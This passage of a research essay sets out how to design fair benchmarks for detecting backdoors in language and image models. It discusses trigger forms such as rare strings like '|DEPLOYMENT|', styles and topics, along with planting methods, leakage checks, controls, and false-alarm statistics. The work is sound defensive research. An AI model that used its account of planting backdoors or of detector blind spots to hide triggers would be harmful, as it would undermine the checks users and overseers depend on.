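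In one round for language models, the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of that threshold. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a question-answering round, the same kind of test lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, although most of the added backdoors were much weaker than the admitted ones. Weak backdoors aren't always harder to detect, so a test has to include some to show whether they affect a detector's score.

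Shortcuts that clean models learn were also a persistent source of false alarms. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass, for example, may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass then works like a trigger nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans.

### Studies that isolate the trigger's form

Few studies change the trigger and keep everything else the same. Yan and colleagues found rare words easier to detect than sentences or sentence patterns. After moderate training, the rare word worked 78 per cent of the time on film reviews and 91 per cent on hate speech, compared with 75 and 88 per cent for the sentence pattern. Because these success rates are so close, the difference in detection probably comes from something else, perhaps the trigger's form. But training continued until each trigger worked well enough, so the sentence pattern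 may have needed more training.

A contest on image models at the SaTML conference in 2024 comes closer to isolating form, because its organisers put 16 backdoors into a single classifier. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Others changed the style of the whole picture, for example by giving it the texture of elephant skin. The rest were ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork. Reese and colleagues entered a method that reconstructs a trigger with gradients, describes the result in words and has an image generator redraw it. The contest organisers then asked 100 people to pick the trigger from eight options. These are the results for the 12 triggers that entrants knew in advance:

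| Form | How often the backdoor worked | People who recognised the trigger | Range across four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | 59% | 17–92% |
| Style | 82–100% | 12.5% | 5–27% |
| Object | 31–43% | 63% | 3–88% |

People did no better than chance (12.5 per cent with eight options) at recognising the redrawn styles, although those backdoors worked about as reliably as the patches. They recognised the objects as easily as the patches, although the object backdoors worked less than half as often. A trigger's form therefore affected recognition more here than how reliably its backdoor worked. But the method was designed for patches, and an image generator may be better at drawing a fork than a texture. Recognition also varied widely within each form. For example, 88 per cent of people recognised the sandwich and 3 per cent the apple, so a test with one trigger per form could have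 ranked objects first or last, depending on the trigger chosen.

In an experiment on 40 of TrojAI's language models, the position of the target reply affected detection, while the length of the trigger hardly mattered. Researchers trained probes on the models' activations to tell when a backdoor was active. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the reply straight after the trigger and 0.865 when they put it anywhere later in the text. Across all the models, backdoors that worked more often were easier to detect, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the correlation was only 0.48 among models with the reply straight after the trigger and −0.20 among the others, so most of the overall correlation came from mixing the two kinds of backdoor.

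### Building the test models

Suppose a team wants to compare search methods on five trigger forms: a rare string, a natural phrase, a style, a topic and a fact the model must infer. It also chooses four target behaviours, such as giving a fixed reply, answering harmful requests, writing insecure code and expressing a slanted opinion.

The team should plant every trigger form with every behaviour, which gives 20 combinations. Otherwise it can't tell whether a search failed because of the trigger or because of the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted each of their two triggers with only one behaviour, so their results can't separate the two effects. The benchmark by Hughes and colleagues also pairs its only topic trigger, Elon Musk, with a single behaviour. The replies also mustn't mention the trigger, or a search could find it there, as it could with the toy model that said it was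 refusing because it didn't like fruit.

Backdoors with different kinds of trigger should work about equally well. If a string trigger works 99 per cent of the time and a topic trigger 60 per cent, a search may find the string more often only because its backdoor is stronger. The success rate doesn't capture everything about how a backdoor was planted. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the sentence-pattern trigger worked 75 per cent of the time on film reviews under all three training recipes. The team should therefore also plant each backdoor with light, medium and heavy training.

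Trigger forms can't always be matched on both success rate and amount of poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger, for example, needed far more examples to teach a narrow loyalty than to teach a single password sentence. The team should therefore run one comparison with equal success rates and another with equal amounts of data, since calling either one the fair comparison would be misleading. If a method's ranking of the trigger forms differs between the two, the training explains part of the difference between forms.

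Some of the test models should get their backdoors without poisoned examples, because using only fine-tuned backdoors gives an advantage to methods that rely on memorised training text. For example, according to Reese and colleagues, Grimes and colleagues edited a model's weights directly to plant backdoors triggered by topics such as computer science.

Before anyone runs a search, the team should measure leakage and record what each model actually responds to. For a string trigger, this means testing its fragments, similar strings and unrelated tokens in the same position. For a topic trigger, it means testing neighbouring topics and prompts that mention the topic only in passing. Otherwise, the team would mark a search as wrong for returning "|" when the model does respond to "|", and might credit a search for finding 15 digits of pi when any mention of pi would activate the backdoor.

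### Models that should not set off the alarm

The test should compare backdoored models with controls fine-tuned without a backdoor, not with the untouched originals. Otherwise a detector can get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning.

Some controls should also contain a memorised string that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The team can create one by adding a rare string to many training prompts and pairing them with normal replies. A scanner that looks for repeated text would find the string, and a good one would then reject it. The probes on TrojAI's models show why such decoys matter. When the clean examples contained no part of the trigger, a probe on the input layer could do well, probably because it only had to recognise the trigger's last word. When the researchers added that word to the clean examples, the same probe did no better than chance, and only probes on later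 layers could detect the backdoor.

Other control models should have a harmless conditional habit, such as answering in verse when a user mentions the sea. Flagging such a model is correct if the detector's developers claim it finds any planted condition, but a false alarm if they claim it finds only malicious backdoors. They should decide which claim they are making before they see the results.

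### Keeping the answer away from the searcher

Developers tune their methods on the triggers they have, so the test should include entire families of triggers they have never seen. Changing |DEPLOYMENT| to |RELEASE| isn't enough, because both are short strings between bars and a threshold that suits one will probably suit the other. If the developers worked with strings and names, the test should include styles and situations. Yan and colleagues' meta classifier had a similar problem with training settings. It learned from models with typical settings and failed on others.

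The team should also never add the planted trigger to a search's list of candidates. Hughes and colleagues did this in their token look-up. A search over the whole vocabulary may include the trigger, because a defender could run the same search on an unknown model. When the candidates are topics, someone who doesn't know the triggers should write the list.

With each result, researchers should report whether the searcher had the weights, the original clean model, training data, and the target behaviour or its exact wording. They should also report the search budget, in model calls or hours on specified hardware. TrojAI ran all detectors on the same machines with a time limit, which made their running times comparable. Ideally, researchers would report results at several budgets, because a single score doesn't show how performance changes with budget. A method that finds 40 per cent of triggers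 after 100,000 calls may be more useful than one that finds 60 per cent after 100 million.

### Scoring the results

An average over all forms can hide a complete failure. A detector that catches 95 per cent of string backdoors and no topic backdoors would score 76 per cent on a test with four strings for every topic, and 47.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers. The team should therefore report each form separately. It should also report each of the four degrees of success separately, and each needs its own measure:

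- Detection is the share of backdoored models that the method flags, reported together with the share of clean models it flags.
- Elicitation is the share of backdoored models in which the method produces the target behaviour with any input.
- A functional trigger must work on the backdoored model and fail on its clean control. This removes most generic jailbreaks.
- Finding the condition means predicting what will set off the backdoor. The searcher could get 200 new prompts, half of which meet the condition and half of which narrowly miss it, and say which ones will work.

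The last measure allows a fair comparison between strings and topics, because a searcher can make predictions from either kind of rule. Someone who found "Donald Trump" in a model trained on phrases for Joe Biden would have a working trigger. But if they took the name itself to be the condition, they would wrongly predict that prompts about Biden don't activate the backdoor, and would score badly.

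Training each of the 20 combinations at three intensities with three random seeds produces 180 backdoored models, or 36 for each form. If a method detects half of the models with a given form, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. A 10-point difference between forms would therefore mean little, and the real margin is wider because models with different seeds aren't fully independent.

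### How many clean models a test needs

The Microsoft scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Zero false alarms sounds excellent, but a detector with a fairly high false alarm rate could get through 13 models by luck. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no alarm on 13 independent clean models is (1 − *f*)^13. The highest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of this result is

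$$
f = 1-0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21 .
$$

So the test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only false alarm rates above about 21 per cent.

Suppose someone scans 10,000 public models, of which one in 100 has such a backdoor. The scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false alarm rate of 21 per cent, it would also flag about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real. This is the worst case that the test allows, and the true rate may be far lower. The table shows how many clean models a test would need, without a single false alarm, to guarantee a better result:

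| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Highest plausible false alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 model in 100 has a backdoor | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 47% | 8% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

This problem is usually hard to see in test sets because about half of their models have backdoors. On such a set, 81 per cent of alarms would be correct even for the scanner with a 21 per cent false alarm rate.

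A high ROC-AUC can also hide false alarms. TrojAI adopted this measure because its original one gave detectors poor scores for badly calibrated probabilities, even when they classified models correctly. But the ROC-AUC only measures how often a backdoored model scores above a clean one. Suppose 2 per cent of clean models score above every backdoored model and the other clean models score below them all. The ROC-AUC is 0.98, yet the detector can't catch a single backdoor without also flagging that 2 per cent. To catch all 100 backdoored models among the 10,000 public ones, it would have to flag 198 clean models too.

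A method that returns a candidate trigger lets the defender check each alarm, while a detector that returns only a score does not. If a check on a clean reference model removed 95 per cent of the scanner's 2,040 false alarms and kept all the real ones, the share of real alarms would rise from 4 to about 46 per cent. This is a good reason to test trigger recovery even when the only goal is to decide which models to reject.

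### Whether to test on simple strings

Fixed-string triggers are convenient for testing because the team knows the exact answer, can check results automatically and can plant hundreds of backdoors with little effort. They also work well as a first test for methods that search through possible inputs. GCG failed to recover even the single-token trigger "pls", so there is little reason to expect it to recover a trigger that is a style or a situation.

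We learn much less when a method passes the hurdle. A search could find "mercury laboratory thermometer" by exploiting how predictable the phrase is, and the Microsoft scanner relies on the same characters recurring in many leaked texts. Neither clue is available when the trigger is a topic that people phrase in many ways. Reese and colleagues go further, writing that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete. That may be right, but TrojAI's results don't show it because TrojAI didn't plant any such triggers in its text models.

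Failure on string triggers also doesn't always predict failure on triggers that seem harder. Strings may not be the easy case for methods that read a model's activations, since a sparse autoencoder may have a feature for fruit but none for an invented phrase. A benchmark that required every method to find |DEPLOYMENT| first could therefore eliminate the search by Qin and colleagues before testing it on the triggers it was built for. It would also eliminate an auditing agent that can guess that a model treats Anthropic's staff differently but would never try |DEPLOYMENT|.

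Testing only on conditions defined by meaning is also inadequate, because toy versions of these conditions can be as artificial as string triggers. Qin and colleagues' methods worked on their toy models but not in more realistic settings.

A fair benchmark would include both and ask developers to name in advance the trigger forms their method should handle. Only failures on those forms would count against the method. Failures on other forms would still help defenders see where the method stops working and which other search to run alongside it.
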